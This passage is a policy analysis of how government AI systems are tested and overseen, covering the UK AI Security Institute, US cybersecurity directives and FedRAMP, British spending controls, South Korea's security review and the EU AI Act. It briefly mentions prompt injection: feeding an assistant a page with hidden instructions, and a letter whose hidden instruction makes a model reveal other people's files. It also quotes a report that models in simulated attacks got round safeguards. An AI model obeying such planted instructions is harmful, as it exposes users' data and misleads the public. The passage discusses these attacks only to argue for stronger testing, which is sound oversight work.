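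Scale kept DualChem's questions secret so that models could not learn them beforehand. Secrecy would matter even more for a compulsory test, because a company that could lose access to the whole federal government would have a much stronger motive to train its models for the test. GSA could still publish what the test measures and the passing score.

### What the UK institute does for government's own systems

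British ministers describe the UK institute as a source of evidence for decisions that others make. Kanishka Narayan, now the minister for AI, told Parliament in a written answer in April that the institute's role was to study the risks and "inform government decision making" (*Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan, 2026). He added that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. This means that a sector's regulator supervises the AI used by a private hospital or a bank, but a benefits department is itself the point of use and mostly judges its own system.

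*Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to the Commons on 12 October, sets out the government's current work. The institute has more than 100 technical specialists. They were testing the latest company models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, after a short interruption of British access. The statement describes this work as independent testing of advanced AI. The tests examine what the models can do and how well their safeguards hold.

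A different body, the Government Cyber Unit, does the practical security work inside departments. It ran two pilots that used AI to search departments' software for weaknesses, and it found and dealt with 1,352 of them in 548 code repositories belonging to 18 departments. Narayan announced an urgent extension of the programme. This work makes government systems safer, and it may be the largest use of advanced AI for that purpose in Britain so far. But the pilots mostly use AI to test ordinary software, rather than testing the AI that departments use. A department could fix every weakness in its code and still run a model that wrongly flags honest claimants.

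The institute is also working with the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture and digital department to plan how government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. The plan could matter for departments' own agents, since Narayan did not limit it to incidents that companies cause. He mentioned establishing what has gone wrong, containing the risks and supporting the people affected, but did not say who would make the final decisions. The plan would be most useful if it named someone who could order a department to switch off an agent in the first hours of an incident.

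The institute's skills would be easiest to apply to services that talk to the public. The best-known British example is GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers questions about government services. Its team reported on two pilots in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026). The assistant's accuracy was in line with industry benchmarks, and it did better on questions about government than widely used consumer assistants. The answers that the team marked as inaccurate often dealt with only part of the question. The team was open about the mistakes and added links so users could check answers at their source.

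These results are useful, but the team that built the service chose the measure and reported the score. A specialist from the institute would probably also try, for example, talking the assistant into inventing an entitlement or feeding it a page with hidden instructions. No rule requires a department to request such tests before launching a public service, or to fix the problems they reveal.

Some of the institute's influence on departments comes from explaining AI to officials. Peter Wallich, formerly its senior AI risk manager, worked on preparing the government for advanced AI and has described how officials build a basic understanding of what the models can do. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, he said that models in simulated attacks had got round safeguards "in ways institutions were not fully expecting". An official who has seen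 this may ask a supplier better questions. The effect is hard to trace to any particular deployment, and it fades when the official changes jobs.

### From British methods to British rules

The institute is now helping to develop technical standards, which a central agency could eventually adopt. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026) proposes working with companies developing AI on practices that could later inform formal standards, and states that the institute "is not seeking to mandate requirements". The American security standards also began as technical drafts, but they gained force through a law under which a minister turns the drafts into orders. British departments have no equivalent duty to use the institute's work.

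In a speech on the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister compared the present with the early days of factories. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, he said, but they achieved little until 1833, when the state created an inspectorate with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He concluded that a state needs expert institutions as well as laws. The comparison also suggests that expert institutions need laws. The UK institute has over a hundred experts but, unlike the factory inspectors, no Act to enforce.

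The institute's methods already spread without compulsion. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that Inspect, the institute's free software for testing AI models, has users in several other national institutes, including the American one. People adopt it because it saves them work. A department might use Inspect for the same reason, but sharing the software does not oblige anyone to run a particular test or act on a bad score.

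Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose connecting the institute's expertise with government purchasing. The institute would help write the requirements for evaluating AI in sensitive uses, especially critical national infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, which checks the competence of testing bodies, would certify private firms that meet the requirements, giving government a list of firms to hire. The institute would not have to test each system itself, which matters for a body with about a hundred specialists and several hundred possible customers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that ministers would have to widen the institute's mandate, and they warn against having it lead the public sector's use of AI.

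The proposal would bind departments only if another rule required them to have systems evaluated by a certified firm. Without that rule, they could hire an uncertified firm or skip the evaluation, and the list would help only careful buyers. A finance ministry or central digital office could impose the requirement by refusing to fund any high-risk system without a certified test. Firms that depend on repeat business from departments would also have a reason to be lenient, so the institute could repeat a few of their tests each year and publish how often it disagreed with the results.

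### The Commons committee's ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, examined the institute's lack of powers in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. It praised the institute's expertise but stressed that the institute "is not a regulator". Companies cooperate voluntarily, so nothing guarantees that the institute will see a model before release, hear about an incident or get a company to act when the two disagree about a model's safety.

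The committee lists ten gaps in British law and policy. Britain has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. It lacks legal powers to access models, independent checks of companies' safety claims, and sufficient controls on how companies train, contain and use models internally before release. Companies do not have to report incidents or supply evidence of safety before release. The government lacks powers to restrict or halt a deployment, and safeguards for irreversible releases are too weak. The last two gaps concern compensation for harm and protection for whistleblowers.

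Most of these are gaps in authority over developers. As with Australia's planned regulator, closing them could give a benefits department more information about the model it buys, but would not give the institute access to the department's own files, thresholds and caseworkers' logs. Even a power to halt deployment might not apply to a ministry that had connected a model to its payment system, if Parliament wrote that power for companies releasing models.

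Two of the committee's ideas could do more for claimants. It suggests a framework of digital rights with protections and remedies, and wants better liability and redress. Depending on the wording, people might be able to use such rights against public bodies as well as companies. But they would help only after the harm was done, and a claimant who can't pay the rent would struggle to bring a case.

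The committee also holds that a government accountable to Parliament must decide what risk is acceptable. This fits well with letting the institute's tests take effect through another body's rules. The institute can measure how often a system wrongly suspends payments, and a minister, unlike a testing team, can answer to Parliament for the error rate the government accepts.

The government has so far resisted part of the committee's programme. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models in early December 2026. He argued that if Britain acted alone, it might lose access to foreign technology, since most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. This argument is much weaker against compulsory tests of departments' own systems.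 A department cannot move to another country to avoid them. A foreign supplier could refuse to sell to a government that insisted on testing, but government is a large customer, and the tests would not affect the supplier's private business in Britain.

### When the adopting body ignores, weakens or waives a test

Suppose the US centre devised a test for AI agents that can stop a payment. The agency would run its agent on 1,000 past suspensions and report the errors for each large group of claimants. The agent would fail if it was wrong in more than 30 per cent of the suspensions in any of these groups. The benefits agent would fail because its error rate is 20 per cent for claimants with steady wages but 60 per cent for those with irregular hours.

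The budget office might not act on the test. M-25-21 already requires agencies to test, so officials could say the matter was settled, and each agency would keep choosing its own method. Busy officials are quite likely to do this when a test costs agencies money and benefits people with little political influence. The centre could publish the test and hope that agencies adopted it, but it would then be back to giving guidance.

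Even if the budget office adopted a test, a small change in wording could make it ineffective. If the limit of 30 per cent applied to all suspensions together, the benefits agent would pass with 28 per cent. It would also pass if the office kept the separate limits but counted only groups that made up at least a quarter of suspensions, since claimants with irregular hours make up a fifth. Most readers would see either change as a technical simplification. The agency could then truthfully announce that its system had met a federal standard designed by the government's AI experts. Critics would find the system harder to challenge, leaving the claimants worse off than if no test had existed.

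The law on security standards has a partial remedy. The public can comment before the Secretary of Commerce significantly changes a NIST draft, so outsiders have a chance to compare the expert version with the weaker one. A budget office memorandum requires no public comment. An institute could get some of the same protection by publishing its recommended test before any central agency decides on it, along with the results real systems would receive under each version.

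Waivers do the most damage when the person who grants them wants the project to go ahead. Under the American AI rules, that person works for the agency seeking the waiver, and the institute learns of waivers only from the public summaries. The government could keep waivers but move the decision outside the agency. For example, the agency might have to send a waiver request to the budget office with the institute's written opinion attached, and the waiver might lapse after 90 days without a new test. Emergencies would need a faster process, with the institute's opinion following within a week or two.

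An adopted test also lasts only as long as the rule behind it. The Biden administration's memorandum lasted little more than a year before a new president's budget office replaced it. The duty behind the security standards has survived every change of government since 2002, and Congress would have to pass a law to remove it. A memorandum is easier to correct when a test turns out to be badly designed, and AI testing is new enough for that to happen often. The American security model is a reasonable compromise because a statute sets the duty to test and the limits on waivers, while the technical agency can revise the catalogue that contains the test.

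## Binding orders, clearances and spending controls over agencies

NIST's security standards set general duties for American agencies, but agencies have often been slow to fix known weaknesses. In December 2014 Congress also gave one department the power to order civilian agencies to make specific repairs by a set date. No AI safety institute has this power, so the nearest evidence on what binding power achieves comes from computer security and public spending, where some bodies can already give other agencies orders, clear products before agencies use them, or withhold money.

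### How a binding directive works

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, issues the American orders. It is separate from the US centre that tests AI models. According to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), title 44 of the U.S. Code authorises the department to issue "binding operational directives" and requires agencies to comply. The directives put the White House budget office's security policies into effect. They do not apply to national security systems or to certain systems run by the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

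Other agencies were wary of this power at first. Gabriel Taran, a lawyer at the department, recalled that they "didn't trust DHS necessarily to do this", according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Faces Enforcement Issues With Cybersecurity Directives*. Jeanette Manfra, then a senior CISA official, said the department had tried to stick "religiously" to the principle that it should be able to measure compliance independently.

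The best-known directive, BOD 22-01, dates from November 2021 and concerns vulnerabilities, software flaws that attackers can use. Researchers report tens of thousands of new ones a year, but attackers had used fewer than 4 per cent of those on record, according to CISA's *BOD 22-01*. CISA therefore set up a public catalogue of the most important flaws. To be added, a flaw must have a standard identification number, reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and a clear remedy, such as a supplier's update.

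CISA aimed to list a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers were using it. Each entry set a deadline, by default two weeks for recent flaws and six months for those with identification numbers from before 2021. Each agency had to find every affected machine, including any that a contractor ran on its behalf, and install the remedy. If it could not do so in time, it had to isolate the machine or remove it from the network.

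Agencies were expected to report their progress automatically through a shared federal dashboard. From October 2022, any agency that had not yet moved its reporting there had to send an update every two weeks. CISA reported once a year to the Secretary of Homeland Security, the head of the budget office and the National Cyber Director.

CISA did not grant waivers. An agency in serious difficulty had to contact CISA, and the two would work out other protections and an estimated repair date. The agency could not excuse itself, whereas under the US rules on high-impact AI, an agency's own chief AI officer can waive a safeguard.

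The directive also carried no penalty for missing a deadline, as SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes, so pressure to comply had to come from above. FCW's *CISA touts CDM, CyberStat as key cyber compliance tools* (2020) describes management reviews under the budget office's authority, which CISA planned to use to check agencies' reports and find out what was holding the agencies back. An agency head who might ignore CISA would find it harder to ignore the office that reviews the agency's budget.

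### Repair times under a deadline

An earlier directive, from May 2015, has the longest series of measurements. It gave agencies 30 days to fix critical flaws that the department found by scanning their internet-facing systems. The Government Accountability Office's audit *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020) reports the results for four years, each starting on 21 May.

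| Critical flaws | 2015–16 | 2016–17 | 2017–18 | 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed within 30 days | 58% | 87% | 85% | 61% |
| Median time to fix | 16 days | 6 days | 6 days | 11 days |
| Average time to fix | 53 days | 18 days | 13 days | 34 days |

Agencies had no fixed deadline for such repairs before the directive. The series starts on the day of the directive, so it shows that agencies got faster under a deadline but not how long repairs took before. The average is much higher than the median because a few flaws stayed open for a very long time.

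Officials blamed the decline in the last year on a 35-day government shutdown, when many of the people who fix flaws were on compulsory leave. The shutdown probably explains only part of the decline. If flaws appeared evenly through the year and agencies missed the deadline for every one found during the shutdown or in the 30 days before it, the on-time rate would have dropped from 85 to about 70 per cent. A backlog after the shutdown may account for some of the rest. The order's legal force did not change, so the results depended heavily on whether agencies had staff to carry it out.

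Comparing federal agencies with other organisations gives a better idea of what the duty itself contributes. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) compares the two groups in 2023, using internet scans by Bitsight, a security company. Federal agencies fixed 63 per cent more of the catalogued flaws by CISA's deadline than other organisations did, a difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, federal agencies fixed 53.6 per cent on time, and the others fixed 34.2 per cent.

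The catalogue is public, so both groups had the same advice, and the duty to follow it is a likely reason for the difference. But federal agencies also differ in other ways, such as the help they get from CISA. Bitsight could detect only about a fifth of the catalogued flaws, mostly those visible from the internet. Even with a binding order, federal agencies missed the one-week deadline almost half the time.

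CISA's own figures come closer to separating the effect of the order from the effect of the information CISA provides. In *KEV Catalog Reaches 1000*, the CISA officials Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley reported that the share of catalogued flaws left open for 45 days or more had dropped by 72 per cent in agencies bound by the directive. It had dropped by 31 per cent among state and local governments and infrastructure operators that received CISA's scan results voluntarily and were not under orders. If half of the flaws had originally stayed open that long in both groups, the share would now be 14 per cent in the bound agencies and about 35 per cent in the others. The officials did not give the starting levels, and they were assessing their own programme. Still, both comparisons point the same way, and the difference is large enough to suggest that a duty to fix flaws adds something to good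 information.

The Register reported that a civilian agency missed its deadline for fixing a flaw in Adobe's ColdFusion software by more than three months, and attackers used the flaw to break in.

### Orders that CISA could not check

Agencies were much slower when an order required more than an update. A 2016 directive gave them 45 days to secure vulnerable network equipment such as firewalls. They had dealt with about half of the devices after six months and finished in October 2018, almost two years late. Some devices were too old to repair and others supported essential services, so agencies could not simply switch them off. They secured more than 11,000 devices in total, but GAO notes that the department relied on agencies' own reports because it could not scan inside their networks. The department recorded every agency as finished, although two of the twelve that GAO examined could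 not show that they were.

A 2017 order to remove products made by Kaspersky, a Russian security company, went much faster. Agencies had 30 days to search for the products, 60 to plan their removal and 90 to start removing them. By April 2018 all had either removed them or declared that they had none. The order was easy to interpret, since a product is either on a system or not, and ten of the twelve sampled agencies found nothing to remove. Congress also wrote the ban into law.

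Of the five directives that GAO studied, the department independently checked compliance with two and relied on agencies' own reports for the other three. One directive also required the department to assess the government's most important systems in depth, but it completed only 61 of the 142 assessments due in 2018 and 73 of the 142 due in 2019. These assessments are closer than automated scans to the work an AI institute would do, because specialists had to study each system separately. When GAO followed up its recommendations, it recorded that the department had merged several assessments into one, hired more assessors and expected to assess all the most critical systems every three years.

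In 2021 CISA also adopted a procedure for checking some of the agencies' reports, chosen according to risk, but false reports continued. In September 2025 CISA's emergency directive *ED 25-03* required agencies to find all their Cisco firewalls of certain types, check for signs of an intrusion, disconnect devices that Cisco no longer supported and update the rest. That November, The Record reported that agencies had marked some devices as "patched" after installing a version that was still vulnerable. CISA discovered this by analysing the data the agencies had submitted, which evidently included more than a yes or no on whether each device was safe, since that answer alone would have hidden the error.

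### The 2026 directive and a smaller CISA

On 10 June 2026, CISA replaced BOD 22-01 with BOD 26-04, which keeps the catalogue but no longer sets a separate deadline for each flaw in it. The deadline now depends on whether the machine is reachable from the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker could automate the whole attack, and whether the attacker would gain partial or total control. If all four factors are at their most serious, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must check whether anyone has already broken in. The least urgent flaws can wait until the system's next major upgrade.

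Part of the reason is that AI now helps people find flaws faster than organisations can repair them. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) cites data on organisations of all kinds from the telecoms company Verizon and its partner Qualys. These organisations closed a typical catalogued flaw about as quickly in 2025 as before, but they had 78 per cent more cases to handle, and the share they fixed completely fell from 38 to 26 per cent. Treating every flaw as urgent would not help agencies in this position. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency, only 1 per cent of flaws would have needed a repair within three days, while 60 per cent could have waited for an upgrade.

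Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the new deadlines, so there is no evidence yet on how well they do. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue, wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could manage three days. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and noted that the guidance did not address flaws that have no patch.

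The clock starts when CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue or when the agency detects the flaw on a machine and updates the dashboard, whichever happens first. Sistany considers this unusual, because laws on software security mostly impose duties only after someone has exploited a flaw. An agency might look less for flaws if finding one starts the clock. CISA can limit this problem because it required automatic reporting before it set deadlines based on the reports, so an agency that stopped looking would leave a visible gap in the data. Sistany concludes that a regulator can control a decision directly only if it can see the information behind it.

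Agencies would face the same temptation with AI. If they had to repair any system with an error rate above 30 per cent for a group of claimants, the safest course for the benefits agency would be not to measure errors by group. For such a rule to work, the reviewer would need the individual test results or a copy of the system to test.

CISA's staff fell from about 3,300 in January 2025 to 2,389 in December, according to MeriTalk, and its acting director told Congress in March 2026 that the number had dropped further. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that the president's budget proposed cutting up to 766 more posts, although CISA also planned to hire over 300 people for essential work. In August, several members of Congress asked for an audit of the losses in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026). CISA's legal power is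 as strong as before and its automatic scans need few people, so the cuts are more likely to hurt its ability to question doubtful reports and help agencies that cannot meet a deadline.

### FedRAMP and the queue for clearance

The directives cover systems already in use. Cloud services, which run on a supplier's computers, must also pass a security clearance before federal agencies use them. The White House budget office created the clearance programme, FedRAMP, in 2011, and Congress put it into law in December 2022. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the programme.

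A supplier on the traditional route documents how its product meets NIST controls, more than 300 for a product of moderate impact. An accredited private assessor tests the controls. A federal agency that wants the product acts as its sponsor, reviews the evidence and accepts the risk, and FedRAMP's staff then check the evidence. Other agencies can reuse it instead of repeating the tests, although each still decides for itself whether to use the product. The supplier must keep reporting on its security afterwards.

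This design saves agencies much duplicate work, but it creates two bottlenecks. First, a new supplier has to find an agency to sponsor it, and agencies have little reason to spend months on a review that will mostly benefit others. Second, every file then goes through one small office, where a supplier's wait depends much more on the length of the queue than on how long its own review takes. If the office can finish 50 files a year and 60 are waiting, the next supplier waits more than 14 months, even if its own file takes a week to read. If 60 new files arrive each year, the wait grows by about ten weeks a year.

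Agencies have often bypassed FedRAMP clearance. In December 2019 the Government Accountability Office reported that the 24 largest agencies had increased their FedRAMP authorisations from 390 to 926 in two years, but that 15 of them also used cloud services that had not gone through the programme. One used 90 such services. The budget office required agencies to use the programme but did not effectively monitor whether they did. Slow clearance delays useful products for agencies that comply and gives others a reason to bypass the process, which can weaken security.

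FedRAMP began a redesign, called 20x, in March 2025. It lets suppliers apply without a sponsor and replaces much of the written description with evidence that a computer can check repeatedly. By that summer GSA reported 114 authorisations in the fiscal year so far, more than twice the previous year's total, and an average wait of about five weeks for the programme's review, down from more than a year. Most of these products had taken the traditional route, so the early improvement probably came more from faster handling of the backlog than from the new kind of evidence. The five weeks also exclude the months a supplier may spend preparing.

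GSA then gave priority to AI chat services for federal staff, which shows that a clearance office can review an urgent category first. The review covers security, such as who can reach the agency's data. A chatbot could pass it and still give a claimant the wrong advice, and the benefits agency's AI agent could run on a cleared cloud service and still have a 60 per cent error rate for people with irregular hours.

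Clearance also gives the government a way to contact suppliers later. After CISA's 2025 order on Cisco firewalls, FedRAMP forwarded the text to the security contacts of all its cleared providers (*Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 25-03*, 2025). An AI institute could use a similar contact list to warn every agency and supplier that relied on a faulty model.

### Britain's control of digital spending

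Since 2010, British departments have needed central approval for certain kinds of spending, including spending on technology. This requirement is a condition the Treasury attaches when it delegates spending authority to each department, and does not rest on an Act about technology. Spending without a required approval is irregular, and the department's most senior civil servant has to answer to Parliament for it. Departments therefore have a strong reason to apply, even though the reviewers cannot fine them.

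For much of the 2010s, a department needed approval for a public-facing digital service costing more than £100,000, with higher thresholds for other technology. Specialists at the Government Digital Service could approve a project, attach conditions or refuse. They checked the cost and whether the service would meet users' needs, and could question a weak plan before the department signed a contract. From 2018 departments could instead share their plans well in advance, and the specialists chose which projects to examine closely. This made last-minute delays in approval less likely, but it relied on departments listing their projects honestly.

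The National Audit Office's 2017 report on digital transformation credited the early controls with helping to reduce spending, and the government estimated that they saved more than £1 billion over about five years. Such estimates compare actual spending with what departments had planned. They can be too high if a department asked for more than it expected to get, or would have cancelled the project anyway. They also leave out the drawbacks of delay, such as staff using an old system for six months longer. The savings are good evidence that control over money changes projects, but weaker evidence that it makes them safer.

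DSIT has promised stronger spending controls for high-risk AI, and funding approval for a new system is a natural point at which to require a safety test. In the benefits example, the approving body could release enough money for a trial in one region and withhold the rest until the agency had reported errors for each group. The approving body would need someone able to judge the results, because a specialist in technology contracts may see nothing wrong with an average error rate of 28 per cent.

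### South Korea's security review

South Korea gives the power of review to its intelligence agency, the National Intelligence Service. Under the Electronic Government Act, administrative agencies must protect electronic documents with security measures that the service has confirmed as safe, and the service may check that they do so. Its security rules also require public bodies to submit plans for new information systems for a security review. The Act's requirement applies to parliament, the courts and the election commission only if their own heads consider it necessary. This exception protects their independence from the executive.

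The review has strongly influenced how officials can use generative AI. South Korea long kept many government computers separate from the internet to prevent leaks and attacks, which made commercial chatbots difficult to use for official work. In 2023 the service issued security guidance warning officials not to enter non-public information into tools such as ChatGPT. When the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became popular in early 2025, several ministries blocked it on their computers over concerns about data. Both steps could happen quickly because where information goes is a simple question.

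Blanket separation also blocks harmless uses. In 2025 the service introduced a framework that sorts government information into classified, sensitive and open, with different protections for each. An agency can now more easily use an outside AI model on open information, such as published regulations, while keeping stricter limits on personal files. Like CISA when it moved to graded deadlines, the service concluded that treating everything as equally dangerous was impractical.

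An intelligence agency has the expertise and standing to make ministries take it seriously, but outsiders can see little evidence of how many systems it delays or improves. Its review concerns leaks and attacks, so the benefits agency's AI agent could run on a secure government network and pass the review while suspending the payments of people who had done nothing wrong.

### How an AI fault differs from a missing patch

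Binding power has worked best where the reviewer asked a narrow question, set a date, could check the answer itself and could take a dispute to someone senior. Some AI faults fit this pattern well. Suppose the US centre finds that a hidden instruction in a letter can make a widely used model reveal other people's files, and the supplier fixes this in the next version. A central body could give every agency two weeks to install the new version or disconnect the model from its files, so one finding would protect people in a hundred agencies. The version number would show whether an agency had installed the fix.

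The benefits agent's 60 per cent error rate is harder to fix by order. No supplier offers a patch for it, and CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue only when a remedy exists. The agency could retrain the model, stop using data on weekly pay or hire caseworkers, but nobody could be sure beforehand which would work. An order would therefore work better if it set a result rather than a method. For example, it might require the agent to meet the 30 per cent limit for every large group in a new test on recent cases within three months. Until the agent passed, it could flag files for caseworkers but not stop payments. This restriction would be much like isolating a computer that cannot yet be repaired.

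Checking compliance would also take more work. The reviewer would need recent cases in which the correct outcome was known, and some cases take months to settle. It would have to repeat the check for each agency, because a model's error rate also depends on the claimants and the data. CISA's record with automated scans is therefore too optimistic a guide. Its in-depth assessments of important systems are a closer match, and it completed only about half of those on time.

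Agencies may also resist an AI order more than an order to patch software. A patch takes staff time and may interrupt a service, but no official wants to keep the flaw, whereas the benefits agency wants quick suspensions because they produce the savings its minister has announced. It can also dispute a 30 per cent threshold, but not whether a firewall runs an outdated version. If the dispute went to the minister who had promised the savings, the agency would probably win. Disputes would therefore need to go to someone outside the department, such as the cabinet or the finance ministry, with a rule about whether the agent may stop payments in the meantime.

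## Regulators whose legal powers reach public bodies

When a reviewer and a department both belong to the executive, a minister usually settles their disputes. A regulator established by statute depends less on that minister, because the government cannot remove its powers by rewriting a memorandum. People who think a system has wronged them can complain to the regulator, so it learns of cases that no agency referred. Agencies can challenge the regulator's orders in court, and some laws let complainants sue a regulator that ignores their complaint.

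The American cybersecurity agency CISA also gets its power to order repairs from a statute, but CISA is part of a government department, and a claimant who had lost a payment could not ask it to investigate. A regulator's legal position has drawbacks too, because the regulator has to prove a breach of a legal rule, hear the public body's side and follow a procedure that will survive an appeal. Using the benefits agent despite its 60 per cent error rate for people with irregular hours might be bad policy without breaking any rule that a particular regulator enforces.

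### The EU AI Act's rules for public bodies

The EU's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes between providers, who develop a system, and deployers, who use it. A benefits agency that buys a system is a deployer. If it builds one for its own use, it is usually also a provider and has both sets of duties.

Some uses are illegal for companies and public authorities alike. For example, an authority may not score people on their social behaviour and then treat them badly in an unrelated matter, or use a personality profile alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person. A court or an independent authority must normally authorise each use beforehand. In an emergency the police may start first, but they must apply within 24 hours and stop at once if they are refused. This is one of the few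 powers in any general AI law to approve or block government use of AI in advance.

The Act regulates a longer list of "high-risk" uses without banning them. The list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them, so it would cover the benefits agent. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, test it, keep technical records and design it so that people can oversee it. For most uses on the list, including benefits, the provider checks its own compliance, and no outsider has to approve the system before launch.

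Public bodies must also assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the assessment describes how the agency will use the system, how often and for how long. It also covers which groups the system is likely to affect, what specific harm they might suffer, and how people will oversee the system. Finally, it describes what the agency will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The agency then sends the results to the national regulator on a standard form.

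The agency has to notify the regulator, but it does not have to wait for a reply. It could also complete the form without measuring errors by group. The benefits agency might name people with irregular hours as a group at risk of mistaken suspensions and never mention the 60 per cent. In similar cases it may reuse an earlier assessment or rely on one carried out by the provider. The regulator would at least learn that the system exists, what it is for and whom to ask for the test results.

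A recent change could make those results easier to produce. Testing a system for ethnic bias can require data on ethnicity, and EU privacy law strictly limits the use of such data. Since July 2026, deployers of high-risk systems may use it to find and correct bias, provided that other data would not be sufficient and that they protect the data and later delete it. The change does not require them to look for bias.

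Public authorities must also register their high-risk systems in an EU database. Systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that the public cannot see, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 49*. Registration partly addresses the problem of agencies understating the risk of their own systems. A provider may decide that a system on the list poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt from the high-risk rules, but it must still register the system, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. It must also document its reasoning, which the regulator can request. A regulator could therefore check a sample of these exemptions.

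### National regulators and fines on public bodies

The national regulators are called market surveillance authorities, a term from EU product safety law. They can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), although a separate authority may supervise some fields, such as law enforcement. They can also require an operator to correct a system or withdraw it from use. A regulator with these powers could order the benefits agency to stop its AI agent from suspending payments if it broke the Act's rules.

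Anyone may complain to the authority about a suspected breach. The authority must take complaints into account but does not have to issue a decision on each one. EU data protection law gives people a stronger position, because they can go to court if the regulator does not handle their complaint or report on its progress within three months. The AI Act does entitle people to an explanation from the deployer when a high-risk system's output leads to a decision that seriously affects them. A claimant could use the explanation in an appeal, but it would not by itself restore the payment.

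Each EU member state decides "to what extent" its public authorities can face fines under the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. EU data protection law gives states the same choice, and Germany generally exempts its public authorities from those fines, while the Netherlands does not. A fine on a ministry moves money from one public account to another, so it probably works mostly through bad publicity and the strain on that ministry's budget. A state that exempts its ministries from fines must still let the regulator order them to comply.

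Many EU member states have been slow to set up this supervision. Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, and the European Commission can start legal proceedings against any that did not. By March 2026, only eight had notified the Commission of their required single contact point, according to an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that cites the European Parliament's researchers (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

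The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them. So if an intelligence agency passes a tool to a police force that uses it against ordinary crime, the Act covers that use. The exemption is narrower than Australia's, which applies to the whole defence portfolio.

### The postponed deadlines

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July because technical standards were late and many states had not set up their regulators. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, gives the amended dates.

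| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Most bans | 2 February 2025 |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as benefits, recruitment and policing, including the rights assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that were already on the market or in use | 2 August 2030 |

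The postponement does not mention the Act's section on registration. But an agency can hardly be required to register a high-risk system before the rules defining such systems apply, so the duty to register will probably have little effect until December 2027.

The last date in the table matters most for government. A benefits agency that launched its AI agent on 1 December 2027 could run it for 32 months before the high-risk rules applied, as long as nobody significantly changed the design. At 1,000 suspensions a month and the current error rate, the agent would wrongly stop almost 9,000 payments over that period. The exemption also covers a whole product line. If a supplier sold one copy before the deadline, an agency that bought an identical copy in 2029 would also have until August 2030. Public bodies are still treated more strictly than companies in one respect, because a company's old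 system can stay outside the rules indefinitely if its design doesn't change.

### The European Data Protection Supervisor

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) already has binding powers over AI in the EU's own administration. It has enforced privacy law in about 80 EU institutions, bodies and agencies for two decades, and the AI Act also made it their market surveillance authority. The EDPS's *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration* (2026) lists its powers, which include demanding data, entering premises, inspecting without notice, and restricting or withdrawing a system. The EDPS stresses that it is independent of the European Commission, including when it supervises the Commission's AI.

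*Article 100* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) has also allowed the EDPS to fine EU institutions since August 2025. The limits are €1.5 million for a banned practice and €750,000 for other breaches, compared with €35 million and €15 million for companies, or more for large ones. Such fines would barely affect an institution the size of the Commission, so an order to stop using a system is the more serious threat.

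The EDPS also assesses some biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance or read their emotions, before an institution puts them into service, unless the law lets the institution do its own assessment. The EDPS might later have to investigate a system it had approved, and finding a fault would mean admitting its own mistake. It accepts that the two roles are hard to combine and plans to separate their staff and procedures where necessary. The EDPS (2026) describes a similar separation between its AI work and its older privacy work in its annual report.

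The EDPS has so far mostly prepared for its AI role. It set up an AI unit in October 2024 and surveyed the EU institutions' AI systems in 2025. EU Law Live's *EDPS published first mapping of high-risks AI systems in European institutions* describes the survey as one of the first of its kind by a market surveillance authority. The survey was voluntary, yet it found more than a hundred systems in use or development. The high-risk ones were concentrated in policing, borders and justice, and in recruitment. In March 2026 the EDPS still had to set up procedures for complaints, fines, audits and incident reports. It also had to work out who supervises "hybrid" systems that an EU agency runs with data from national authorities.

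Eunews (2026) quoted the supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, on the delay to the high-risk rules: "Obviously, I cannot be happy about the postponement of the deadlines." He accepted that some changes were necessary. The delay leaves his office with full powers but few AI rules to enforce. Some of the EU's most sensitive systems will have even longer to comply. AI in its large databases on visas, asylum seekers and border crossings generally has until the end of 2030.

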